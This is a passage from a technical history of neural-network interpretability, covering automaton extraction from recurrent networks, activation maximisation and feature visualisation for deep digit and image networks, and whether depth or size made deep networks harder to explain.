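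The parity network does not meet Casey's conditions. During a long run of 0s, the difference a − b settles near 0.31 whether the earlier digits were odd or even, so the network eventually loses the parity. Multiplying all its weights and biases by 2.5 fixes this. The difference then stays near 0.99 for odd and 0.01 for even, and an error of up to 0.05 in each activation at every step does not change any answer. Cutting the activations at 0.5 produces the same automaton for both networks, but only the network with the larger weights has two lasting states.

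Casey's theorem also strengthens the case for the automaton as an explanation. Every regular language has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from the names of its states. All networks that have learned the language therefore lead to the same automaton, so it passes the retraining test. An automaton could pass that test and still describe only the task, like the list of four answers for exclusive-or. The theorem connects the automaton to the hidden layer, but no finite number of test strings can prove that a trained network meets the theorem's conditions.

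Some networks should not be reduced to finite automata. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén agree that a recurrent network can reliably hold an automaton's states as regions of its activation space, but they also show that recurrent networks can learn to predict languages that no finite automaton can process. These networks rely on how the activations move through that space, so dividing it into regions would discard the mechanism.

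### Larger recurrent networks

Boxes become impractical as the hidden layer grows. Dividing each unit's range in two gives 32 boxes for five units, but about 10²¹ for the 70 units of Elman's network. A program needs to record only the boxes the network reaches, but with so many, almost every string may lead to a new one. Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that shortcuts in the clustering can make the automaton less faithful to the network, perhaps even on the training set. They inferred the automaton from the network's inputs and outputs alone, which avoids choosing a partition but leaves the hidden layer unexplained.

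In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici kept the hidden activations but grouped them by what the network does next instead of by distance. This grouping is much closer to Kolen's definition of a state. They applied the method to a network trained to predict language.

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav combined both approaches in 2018 for larger and more modern recurrent networks. Their program uses Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton from queries. It has the network classify chosen strings, builds an automaton that fits the results, and then searches for a string that the two classify differently. To guide the search, it compares the automaton with a coarse partition of the activation space. Where these conflict, the program uses the network's classifications to determine whether to correct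 the automaton or refine the partition.

The partition therefore cannot create false states. The algorithm adds a state only when it has found two strings after which the network classifies the same continuation differently. A poor partition can still make the search stop before it has found all the differences.

The search also revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on its training and test sets, but the program found short strings, such as "25.net", that the network misclassified. The automaton extracted from the parity network, by contrast, did not show that network's fault.

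Researchers also went back to reading single units. In 2015 and 2016, they found units in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Unlike most units in NETtalk, these had simple names, but naming them explains only part of the network, whereas an automaton would give a complete description.

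The survey includes Elman's PCA and the extraction of automata in the history of mechanistic interpretability. It also compares automaton extraction with the current search for circuits, small groups of components that carry out a particular task inside a large language model. Both methods replace a network with a smaller diagram, but they are tested differently. One can test a circuit by removing its components, whereas an automaton's state is a region of activation space, so testing it requires changing the activations. In the parity network, for example, one can set the activations to 0.88 and 0.12 after "11". The network then answers "odd" after a further 0, as it should if box Q means "odd so far".

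## Deep networks for handwritten digits, 2006 to 2009: the first layer could be displayed, the others had to be probed

Elman's recurrent network used the same hidden layer repeatedly. Networks with several different hidden layers had existed since the family tree network of 1986, but they were hard to train and often did worse than shallow ones. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) avoided this difficulty by building a network for handwritten digits one layer at a time.

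Deep networks can need far fewer weights than shallow ones. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, by Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, gives the example of computing the parity of a string of bits. A network with one hidden layer needs a number of weights proportional to the square of the number of bits. A deep network can take the exclusive-or of neighbouring pairs of bits, then of pairs of the results, and so on, so its number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

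### Building a network layer by layer

The building block of Hinton's network is a restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, with the same weights working in both directions and no connections within a layer. The hidden units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. Training takes three steps for each image:

1. Present the image to the visible units and let the hidden units switch on or off.
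2. Use the hidden units to reconstruct the image, then let the hidden units respond to the reconstruction.
3. Raise a weight if its two units were on together more often for the image than for the reconstruction, and lower it in the opposite case.

After training the machine on many images, researchers freeze its weights and use its hidden activations as data for the next machine. The lower layers need no labels because each layer only learns to model the layer below it.

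The network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, and hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Ten units for the digit labels also fed the top layer. Layer-by-layer training brought the error rate on new digits to 2.49%. Adjusting all the layers together and adding more training images lowered it to 1.25%. The training took about a week of computing in total. The best networks trained by ordinary backpropagation, without a design tailored to images, had an error rate of about 1.5%.

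Bengio and colleagues tested which parts of this procedure mattered. They first trained the hidden layers one at a time, which they called pre-training, and then trained the whole network with backpropagation. The second column of results is for networks with only 20 units in the last hidden layer.

| Network | Error on new digits | With 20 units in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, pre-trained as Boltzmann machines | 1.2% | 1.5% |
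| Deep, pre-trained as autoencoders | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Deep, pre-trained with labels | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Deep, no pre-training | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Shallow, no pre-training | 1.9% | 5.0% |

All the networks in the first column classified nearly every training digit correctly. This puzzled the group, who believed that poor training kept deep networks from performing well. They suggested that without pre-training, the top of the network can fit the training digits by itself, even if the lower layers do little more than scramble the image. When they limited the last hidden layer to 20 units, the training error of the deep network without pre-training rose from 0.004% to 0.59%, while the pre-trained ones stayed at 0%. Low training error was therefore not good evidence that the lower layers had learned useful features.

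### Strokes in the first layer

A unit in the first hidden layer of Hinton's network has 784 weights, one for each pixel. Printing each weight as a shade of grey at its pixel's position gives a picture, usually called a filter. Like the diagrams of the family tree network, the picture is readable because everyone knows what each weight's input represents. Many filters look like pen strokes in networks trained on digits, and like edges at a particular angle in networks trained on small pieces of photographs.

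A second-layer unit has 500 weights, one from each first-layer unit. The first-layer units have no natural order, and listing them differently would completely change a grid of the weights. A patient reader could still look up the filter that belongs to each weight. A third-layer unit's weights come from second-layer units, which have no filters to look up. Of the roughly 1.66 million weights in Hinton's network, less than a quarter (392,000) connect to pixels.

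Hinton and colleagues could also look inside their network by running it downwards to generate images. When they held the label "2" on, let the top two layers influence each other for many rounds and passed the result down to the pixels, the network drew a 2. They described this as looking into the network's mind and insisted that they meant "mind" literally. In their view, a mental state is the imagined state of the world that would make an internal representation accurate. The drawings show what the whole network associates with a label, but many units contribute to each drawing, so it does not show what any one unit does.

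### Three ways to picture a deeper unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted a picture for any unit in any layer. They used deep belief networks, which are stacks of Boltzmann machines like Hinton's, and stacks of denoising autoencoders, each of which learns to rebuild a clean input from a corrupted copy. Both kinds of network had three hidden layers. They trained both on 2.5 million handwritten digits, many artificially distorted, and on 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels taken from photographs.

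Their main method, activation maximisation, searches for the input that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly:

x* = the input x that maximises hᵢⱼ(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here θ stands for the trained weights and biases, which stay fixed, and hᵢⱼ is the summed input to unit i in layer j, before the sigmoid. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Fixing it at ρ prevents the search from raising the response just by scaling up all the pixel values.

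For a first-layer unit the answer is the filter itself, rescaled to length ρ. With two pixels, weights of 3 and 4, and ρ = 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8). For deeper units there is no such formula, so Erhan's group searched step by step:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate how the unit's response would change with each pixel.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the response.
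4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the data set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the response hardly rises any more.
6. Start again from other random images, nine in all, and keep the result with the strongest response.

The pixels of the result may lie outside the range found in real images. Keeping them between 0 and 1 made the pictures worse.

The second method works only for the deep belief network. It holds one hidden unit on, generates many images from the top down, as Hinton had done with labels, and averages them. The third method, from earlier work by Honglak Lee's group, adds up the filters of the previous layer, each multiplied by the weight of its connection to the chosen unit. Erhan's group kept the 100 filters with the strongest connections.

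Activation maximisation and the sum of filters are closely related. Take a second-layer unit that receives v₁σ(w₁ · x) + v₂σ(w₂ · x) + …, where the w's are first-layer filters. The direction in which its response rises fastest is

v₁σ′(w₁ · x)w₁ + v₂σ′(w₂ · x)w₂ + …

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. When every first-layer unit receives a sum near zero, all these slopes are about ¼, and the direction is the same as the sum of filters. When some first-layer units are fully on or off, their slopes are nearly zero and they drop out of the direction, but the sum of filters still includes them.

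### Pseudo-digits, gratings and corners

Activation maximisation produced pictures that looked like pseudo-digits for some third-layer units trained on digits. In the networks trained on photographs, it produced striped gratings for second-layer units of the deep belief network, and some units in the second and third layers of the autoencoder network appeared to detect corners. For the same units, the averaged images nearly always looked like one digit or two superimposed digits, and the sums of filters usually showed only parts of what activation maximisation showed. Erhan and colleagues preferred activation maximisation but acknowledged that they had no objective way to compare the three methods.

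The pictures also showed that judging a network by its first layer alone could be misleading. In the deep belief network trained on photographs, the second layer had units that responded to edges and gratings, even though the first-layer filters lacked the clean edges usually found in such networks. A reader who saw only those filters might have dismissed the network as a bad model.

The group was most surprised by how little the starting image mattered. A third-layer unit's response is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks, but most of the nine starting images led to roughly the same picture and a similar maximum response. The group also fed the picture found for each unit to the other units, and most of these pictures strongly activated only the unit they were made for.

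This regularity disappeared when they enlarged the pieces of photographs from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 pixels. The search no longer led to a single picture, and the averaged images became meaningless. They suspected that the methods had worked only because digits and very small pieces of photographs are simple, and they doubted that a simple picture would exist for deep units trained on larger images. They were more hopeful about convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

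The nine searches started from different images but used the same network. Their agreement means that the search is reliable for one set of weights. It doesn't show whether a network retrained from other random weights would have similar units.

### What one best input leaves out

Even when every start leads to the same picture, the unit can have more than one cause. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ measure how much of two different strokes an image contains, and that a second-layer unit receives

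σ(10x₁ − 5) + σ(10x₂ − 5)

Either stroke alone is enough to raise this sum. The table gives its value for two kinds of image at two lengths:

| Image | Length 0.6 | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One stroke only | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Equal mixture of both strokes | 0.64 | 1.78 |

At length 0.6, the search ends near one stroke or the other, depending on where it starts. At length 1, it ends at the mixture from every start. If each real image contains only one of the strokes, the picture found at length 1 shows a combination that never occurs, and neither the picture nor the agreement between starts reveals that the unit detects either stroke. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found such hybrids in a much larger network, where one unit's picture combined a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever the search began.

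The best input also shows only the top of the unit's range. In the illustrative symmetry network, unit A responds most strongly to 111000, which has an imbalance of 7. But the unit comes on even for an imbalance of 1, and the network depends on the boundary between 0 and 1. Seeing 111000 alone would not reveal that the unit helps to detect symmetry. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* recovers some of the missing information by also showing how an input can change while the unit stays active.

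Finally, the formula contains none of the weights that lead out of the unit. Reversing the sign of all these weights would reverse the unit's effect on the answer but leave the picture unchanged. Activation maximisation helps to name a unit, but it provides no evidence about what removing the unit would do. Mueller and colleagues therefore value such pictures as a source of hypotheses about what a network represents.

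### From activation maximisation to feature visualisation

The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits Erhan's group with introducing activation maximisation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the same idea to convolutional networks that classify photographs. But another 2013 result showed why larger images would be a problem.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel were enough to make networks with two hidden layers misclassify every training digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits unreadable to people, but about half were still classified correctly. In photographs, the changes found by the search were hardly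 visible. So a search through all possible images can find inputs that affect a network strongly for no reason a person can see.

Activation maximisation is also a search of this kind. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by researchers at Google, reports that without further constraints it fills photograph-sized images with fine, meaningless patterns. Researchers therefore added conditions that keep the image natural. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because earlier pictures had been hard to recognise. The 2017 article sorts the conditions into three families:

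- penalising fine detail, for example by blurring the image at every step, which also weakens genuine edges
- shifting, turning or resizing the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain
- using a second model that has learned what natural images look like, which gives the most realistic pictures but makes it unclear which details come from the network under study

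*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a newer variant that represents the image as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave fixed and changes only their positions during the search.

Under these conditions, the method produced pictures for the units of GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on photographs. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the article, describes a progression from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

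The article also looked for what else activated a unit by generating several pictures at once and rewarding differences between them. One unit's single picture suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the additional pictures had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs that activated it broadly confirmed this, though one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, a combination the researchers had no single name for. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units.

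### Checking the pictures

Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Robert Geirhos and others as evidence that feature visualisations can have compelling structure but be only weakly related to the computation they are meant to explain.

Choosing among several runs is also a problem. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, every run gave a face-like image, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activity. Erhan's rule of keeping the strongest of nine results would have discarded it. The paper recommends choosing by inspection instead, though the risk is that someone who expects a face will choose the image that looks most like one. The paper also warns that the images push the model beyond anything in natural data, so they may reflect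 quirks of the model rather than of the brain.

One can test a unit's name more directly by predicting that new images of the named concept will activate the unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates such images and measures how many activate the unit above a threshold that only 1% of its ordinary responses exceed. If few do, the name is probably wrong. A high proportion shows that the concept is enough to activate the unit, but the unit may still respond to other things.

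### Single units and random directions

All these methods assume that a single unit is the right thing to picture. Szegedy and colleagues, who included Erhan, questioned this. They compared the two searches

unit i: the image x with the largest φᵢ(x)

random direction v: the image x with the largest v · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations and v gives each unit a random weight. They searched through real images that the network had not trained on, so neither search could produce artificial patterns. For both digits and photographs, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. For example, one random direction for digits picked out images with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

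Their evidence was rows of images judged by eye, and they did not count how often either kind of direction made sense. If a layer gives similar images similar activations, many directions will produce rows of similar images, whether or not the rest of the network uses those directions.

Later measurements favoured single units over random directions, but not by enough to rule out the other view. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier research in which units matched recognisable concepts more closely than random directions did. The 2017 article on feature visualisation reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

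*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes both findings and a later argument that whether the units' own directions are special depends on the network's design. Sigmoids, for example, make them special, while linear units do not. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this idea with new activation functions that single out other directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions and no longer around the units' own.

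Units with recognisable meanings are not always important. Hu and colleagues report that how selectively a unit responds can be a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. But *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found many units with recognisable meanings in modern image networks, and changing some of them affected the output.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, quantified the comparison for 12 language models, networks trained to predict text. They gave two models the same 627 sentences, matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, and measured how well the matched pairs correlated on sentences not used for the matching. Then they randomly rotated one model's activations, which replaces each unit with a mixture of many units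 but preserves the distances between activation vectors. If units matched no better than random directions, the rotation would not change the correlations.

The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that occurred in all 12 pairs of models. Correlations also fell when the researchers matched the models' units to human brain responses, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Units also matched linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than random directions did. But a rotation chosen to give the best possible match outperformed the original units, so the researchers call the units "partially canonical". They also cite a study by Meenakshi Khosla and others that found an advantage for single units in networks for vision and hearing.

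The best match, between two copies of one small model trained from different random weights, had an average correlation of only 0.30. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found no units with the same function in their three copies of NETtalk, but a resemblance this weak would have been hard to see by eye.

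## Why the methods did not carry over to deep networks: the cases compared

Between 1986 and 2009, researchers explained networks with two to 3,000 hidden units. The table lists the main cases and the tests each explanation passed: naming the units, predicting the network's answers, holding up after retraining, and predicting the effect of removing a part.

| Network | Hidden units | Hidden layers | What people explained | Tests passed | Left out |
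|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 1 | Every unit | Naming, prediction, removal; retraining in general terms | Almost nothing |
| Mirror symmetry | 2 | 1 | All 17 weights and biases | Naming, prediction, removal; retraining in general terms | How often training finds this solution |
| Spelling to meaning | 20 | 1 | How a distributed code tolerates damage | Removal | What each unit stands for |
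| Family trees | 30 | 3 | Four units in the first layer | Naming, for those four | The step from a person to the answer |
| NETtalk | 80 | 1 | Average patterns for 79 letter-sound pairs | Retraining | Most single units |
| Linear autoencoder | any number | 1 | The function and the subspace | Prediction, retraining | What each unit does |
| Networks imitated by TREPAN | up to 40 | 0 or 1 | Answers as a decision tree | Prediction, for 86–96% of examples | The hidden layer |
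| Elman's grammar network | 70 in the main layer | 1 main layer, reused for every word | A few directions in the activations | Naming, for directions | The effect of changing them |
| Networks reduced to automata | a few | 1, reused for every symbol | A machine for the whole language | Prediction for most strings, retraining | Whether the network has those states |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 3 | First-layer filters, pictures for some deeper units | Naming, for some units | How the layers work together |

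Only the two smallest networks come close to passing every test. Removal appears in just three rows, mostly because nobody reported trying it on the other networks. The explanations cover less as the networks grow, but the table cannot show why, because the networks differ in several ways at once. For example, the digit network had more layers than NETtalk, but also far more units and a different kind of input.

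### Layers without names on either side

In a network with one hidden layer, every hidden unit connects directly to the inputs and the outputs, and people know what both stand for. With two hidden layers, each hidden unit connects directly to either the inputs or the outputs, but not both. With three, the units in the middle layer connect only to other hidden units, and people don't know in advance what those stand for.

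In the family tree network, 216 of the 576 connections join hidden units to each other, compared with about three-quarters of the connections in the 2006 digit network.

A reader who labels a unit in a middle layer relies on the labels of the units below it, so mistakes spread upwards. Suppose that a reader labels 90% of first-layer units correctly. To label a higher unit correctly, the reader must interpret that unit's weights correctly, again with a 90% chance, and have correct labels for the three lower units that matter most to it. If the errors are independent, 66% of the second-layer labels are right (0.9 × 0.9³), and only 25% of the third-layer labels (0.9 × 0.656³). Real mistakes can be subtler. Hinton called the same unit "generation" in one paper and "age" in another, and any account of the next layer would inherit that ambiguity.

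This explains why Hinton had only a hypothesis about the twelve units in the middle of the family tree network, but not why he published no labels for the six units of the last hidden layer. Each of those six units has 24 outgoing weights, one for each named person, so a diagram of them would have been the same size as the famous one for the first layer. Bullinaria later used output weights this way to interpret his version of NETtalk.

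The lack of names for hidden units is also a problem only when reading weights. A researcher who records what a unit responds to can label it without knowing anything about the layers below. *Network Dissection* (2017) does this for image networks by checking single units against a list of recognisable concepts, and reports that interpretability, measured this way, can increase with depth. The label identifies what a unit responds to, such as dogs, but doesn't explain how the earlier layers distinguish dogs from cats.

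### Folding the plane

The number of if-then rules can multiply from layer to layer, because each condition in a higher layer stands for many rules in the layer below. Combinations can be counted more exactly in networks of rectified units, which output their summed input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

In a network with two inputs, each rectified unit in the first hidden layer switches between off and on at a straight line in the input plane. A part of the plane where no unit switches is called a linear region, and within it the whole network computes a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A list of all the regions with their formulas would completely describe the network's function, with one entry per region.

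For one hidden layer, the largest possible number follows from drawing the lines one at a time. The first line cuts the plane in two. The second crosses the first and adds two regions, the third crosses both and adds three, and so on. With 16 units the maximum is

1 + (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 16) = 137

With *n* inputs and *m* hidden units, the maximum is the number of ways to choose at most *n* of the *m* units.

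Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that several layers can produce many more regions from the same number of units. Their construction works by folding. Two rectified units can compute the two parts of

f(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2)

f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4, so if the next layer receives only f, it cannot distinguish them. Any boundary in that layer at f = 0.4 corresponds to two boundaries in the original input, at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8.

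With two inputs, a layer of four units can fold a square once from left to right and once from top to bottom, so that its four quarters lie on top of one another. Three such layers stack 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 small squares. A fourth layer of four units draws four lines across the stack, which cut the square into 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. Unfolding copies those 11 regions into each of the 64 squares:

64 × 11 = 704

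Four layers of four units can therefore have at least 704 regions, compared with at most 137 for a single layer of 16. Another folding layer of four units would raise the lower bound to 2,816, whereas adding four units to the single layer would raise its maximum only to 211. No arrangement of 16 rectified units can have more than 65,536 regions, the number of on-off combinations of 16 units. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, made the first version of this argument, with a bound that grows by a factor of two per layer in this example instead of four.

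### Regions that training does not produce

The figure of 704 depends on specially chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to these weights would not destroy the regions, so random weights have some chance of producing as many, though that chance may be very small.

Trained networks seem to have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, counted the regions in which the same units are on, of which there are always at least as many as linear regions. For typical random starting weights, they estimated the average number for N units and n inputs as

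Nⁿ / n!

This estimate does not depend on the number of layers. For 16 units and two inputs, it gives 16²/2 = 128, whether the units are in one layer or four.

They then tried to make a network use more regions by training it to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task for which extra regions would be useful. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units, 96 in total, and started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The number grew during training, but never by more than a small factor. Montúfar's formula shows that some choice of weights would give a network of this shape at least 34.7 million regions.

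To have many regions, a network needs units that switch on and off many times as the input moves in one direction. This takes very large weights or careful coordination between them, and ordinary training seems to produce neither. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem assumes that the units' inputs do not change too steeply. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this during training, but their experiments support it for small networks. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of this research, some of their experiments even suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

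This weakens the argument that deep networks are hard to explain because their regions multiply. Depth can still help, however. Montúfar and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 20 units and another with two layers of 10 on the same curved boundary, and the deeper one followed the boundary more closely.

The number of regions is also a poor measure of how hard a network is to explain. The folded network has at least 704, but a few sentences can describe them all because they are 64 copies of the same 11 regions. A shallow network with many inputs can have far too many regions to list. A single layer with NETtalk's dimensions, 203 inputs and 80 hidden units, could have up to 2⁸⁰ regions, about 10²⁴, if its units were rectified.

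### Units with several roles

Most hidden units in NETtalk took part in more than one regularity. NETtalk had only one hidden layer, so depth cannot be the cause of this problem. Depth may make it worse, because if a lower unit has three roles, a weight from it to a higher unit could reflect any of them.

The number of units in a layer may matter more. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) compares convolutional networks that were trained to recognise handwritten digits and had last hidden layers of different widths. The researchers generated pictures for single units and for typical patterns of activation across the layer. In a narrow network, the two kinds of picture were equally easy to interpret. In a wide one, the pictures for single units made no sense, but the pictures for patterns were more detailed and separated different ways of writing the same digit. The wider layer contained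 more information that people could recognise, but less of it was in individual units. NETtalk similarly had a readable cluster tree but unreadable individual units.

By contrast, *Network Dissection* reports that tripling the width of one layer in AlexNet, an image network, from 256 units to 768 increased the number of units that matched recognisable concepts. A later version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of different concepts.

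The two results are hard to compare because AlexNet had learned to recognise scenes in photographs, which contain many nameable things, while a handwritten digit has few nameable parts. A network with more named units may also have more units that have no name. Widening a layer can leave its units readable, but it does not reliably separate their roles.

### Explanations that nobody could reuse

Retraining changes the units of shallow networks too, so this cannot by itself explain why deep networks were harder to interpret. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found no matching units in three copies of NETtalk, and even the symmetry network does not always give its largest weight to the same pair of digits.

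Explanations of hidden units did not accumulate from one study to the next. According to the history by Mueller and colleagues, researchers before 2012 generally built a new network for each study and did not share it. A label for a hidden unit was therefore useful only to one group, and only while that group kept the weights. Relabelling two units after each training run is quick, but relabelling 3,000 would have meant repeating a large project.

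After 2012, researchers increasingly studied a shared set of trained networks, beginning with AlexNet. These networks were larger and more opaque than earlier ones, but for the first time many people could work on explaining the same network. Because everyone had the same weights, one researcher's label for a unit remained useful to others, even if retraining would have produced different units.

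Some properties do persist when a network is retrained. Simon and colleagues list representations shared across models among the regularities that a theory of deep learning should explain. The stability of NETtalk's cluster tree was an early example, though it was observed in only three networks.

### From symptoms to pixels

Most inputs to the networks of the 1980s and 1990s were things with names, such as people, letters, DNA bases and symptoms. A doctor can understand and dispute a rule that patients over a certain age with a certain symptom are at high risk. A rule extracted from a digit network might be that the image is a 7 if pixel 300 is dark and pixel 412 is light. Even if this rule were exactly right, nobody could learn much from it. The same problem would arise in a network with one hidden layer or none.

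The change of inputs helped other methods, since researchers can print weights from pixels as pictures, which they cannot do with weights from letters.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that deep networks have an advantage in using raw inputs, which are at least intuitively meaningful, while a simpler model may depend on heavily engineered features whose weights nobody can interpret. But rules and importance scores have to refer to single inputs, and a single pixel is less meaningful than a whole image.

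Named inputs also meant that people had done part of the task before training began. In the pneumonia case, they had chosen and named the 63 values that described each patient. A network that starts from pixels has to find useful features itself, and it does much of this in its lower layers. The change from symptoms to pixels therefore tended to come with the change from one layer to several, which makes it difficult to separate their effects on interpretability.

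### Depth or size

Sorting four of the networks by depth and size makes the dispute easier to follow.

| | Up to 30 hidden units | 80 or more hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Symmetry: people named every unit | NETtalk: people named only a few units |
| Three hidden layers | Family trees: people named four units | Digits: filters in the first layer, pictures for some other units |

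The top row supports the view that size was the problem, since NETtalk's hidden units were hard to name even though it had no extra layers. Mueller and colleagues take this view in their history, without referring to depth. They argue that larger networks encoded more rules, so beyond a certain size people could no longer read the extracted rules and trees, and researchers turned to visualisation instead.

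The left column is weaker evidence than it seems that depth made networks hard to interpret. Hinton published the weights of only the first hidden layer, so we do not know how many of the other 18 units he could have named. Piercey and Dawson's version of the task had a single hidden layer of six units, and only two were easy to name. But they also changed the inputs and the type of unit, so their result does not isolate the effect of depth.

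*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) makes a formal case that depth is a separate cause. It examines how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision, such as whether changing at most *k* of the inputs would change that decision. For the symmetry network given the input 110011, the answer is yes even when *k* is 1, since changing any digit breaks the symmetry.

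For a network without hidden units, it is easy to determine whether changing at most *k* inputs can change the answer. One ranks the inputs by how much changing each would push the weighted sum towards the other answer, changes the top *k*, and checks the result. With hidden layers the problem is NP-complete, because a change that does nothing alone may matter in combination with another. But this is already true for networks with only a few layers, so it does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones.

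To find a difference, Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory that treats *k* as a small number and measures how the difficulty grows with the rest of the problem. In this theory, the question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers of weights than for networks with 6. The proof limits the number of digits in each weight and assumes that certain classes of problems, defined by logic circuits of increasing depth, become harder at every step. Most researchers in the area believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

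The result is about depth itself, but it has little bearing on the networks of the 1990s. Six layers of weights means five hidden layers, so the "shallow" networks in this comparison are deeper than any of the layered networks in the table. The proof also concerns the worst cases, and a trained network may be easier. Difficulty for a computer also differs from difficulty for a reader. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision is NP-complete even for a decision tree, the kind of model TREPAN produces because people can read it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability.

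Recurrent networks offer a more direct test of the effect of depth, because they add depth without adding weights. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that a recurrent network is equivalent to a feedforward network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer, so a network that reads 1,000 symbols is 1,000 layers deep. Yet an automaton with a handful of states can describe what it does, and Elman could follow whether the main subject was singular or plural along one direction in the space of hidden-unit activations for as long as it mattered.

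The recurrent networks could be explained despite their depth because a label found at one step applies at all the others. In the digit network, each layer has its own units, so a reader has to work out new labels for each layer. Depth therefore makes a network harder to read when adding layers also adds units to label. However, the recurrent networks were small and their tasks simple, and small errors could still build up from step to step.

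*Fit without fear* (2021), a review of the mathematics of deep learning, describes the importance of depth as still poorly understood. Adding layers appears to affect a network very differently from widening the existing ones, even if the total number of weights is the same. The number of weights is therefore too simple a measure of size to settle the dispute.

The complexity of the task may matter more than either. In *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, agents try to work out the decision tree that a model computes. Most agents were more than 95% accurate when the tree had one level, but every method scored between 57% and 61% when it had four. These levels measure the depth of the tree, not of the network. As the trees grew, one family of methods, based on how the output changes with small changes inside the model, increased its advantage in finding which inputs mattered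 from 6.1 to 22.7 percentage points. This did not help with the exact thresholds, so overall accuracy stayed low.

Of the older cases, the symmetry network needed one rule for all 64 strings, so it could be explained briefly. NETtalk had to learn the many irregularities of English spelling, so any faithful explanation of it would have to be longer.

### What nobody had tried

The proofs that rule out some kinds of explanation already apply to networks with one hidden layer. For example, no short list of ordinary if-then rules can describe a network that computes parity. These proofs therefore cannot explain why the methods stopped working when researchers added more layers.

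Much of the rest was possible but untried. Hinton could have removed each of the family tree network's 30 hidden units in turn and asked the network all 104 questions each time, which would have taken 3,120 runs. Training took 150,000 runs, because the network went through 100 facts 1,500 times. With about 2% of the computation used for training, he could have found out which facts depend on the "nationality" unit and whether any unit in the middle layer performs a single inference.

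The mathematics for activation maximisation was also available in 1986. In 2009, Erhan's group needed to know how to change each pixel to increase a hidden unit's activation. Backpropagation gives these changes if it starts from the hidden unit instead of the error and continues one step further, to the pixels.

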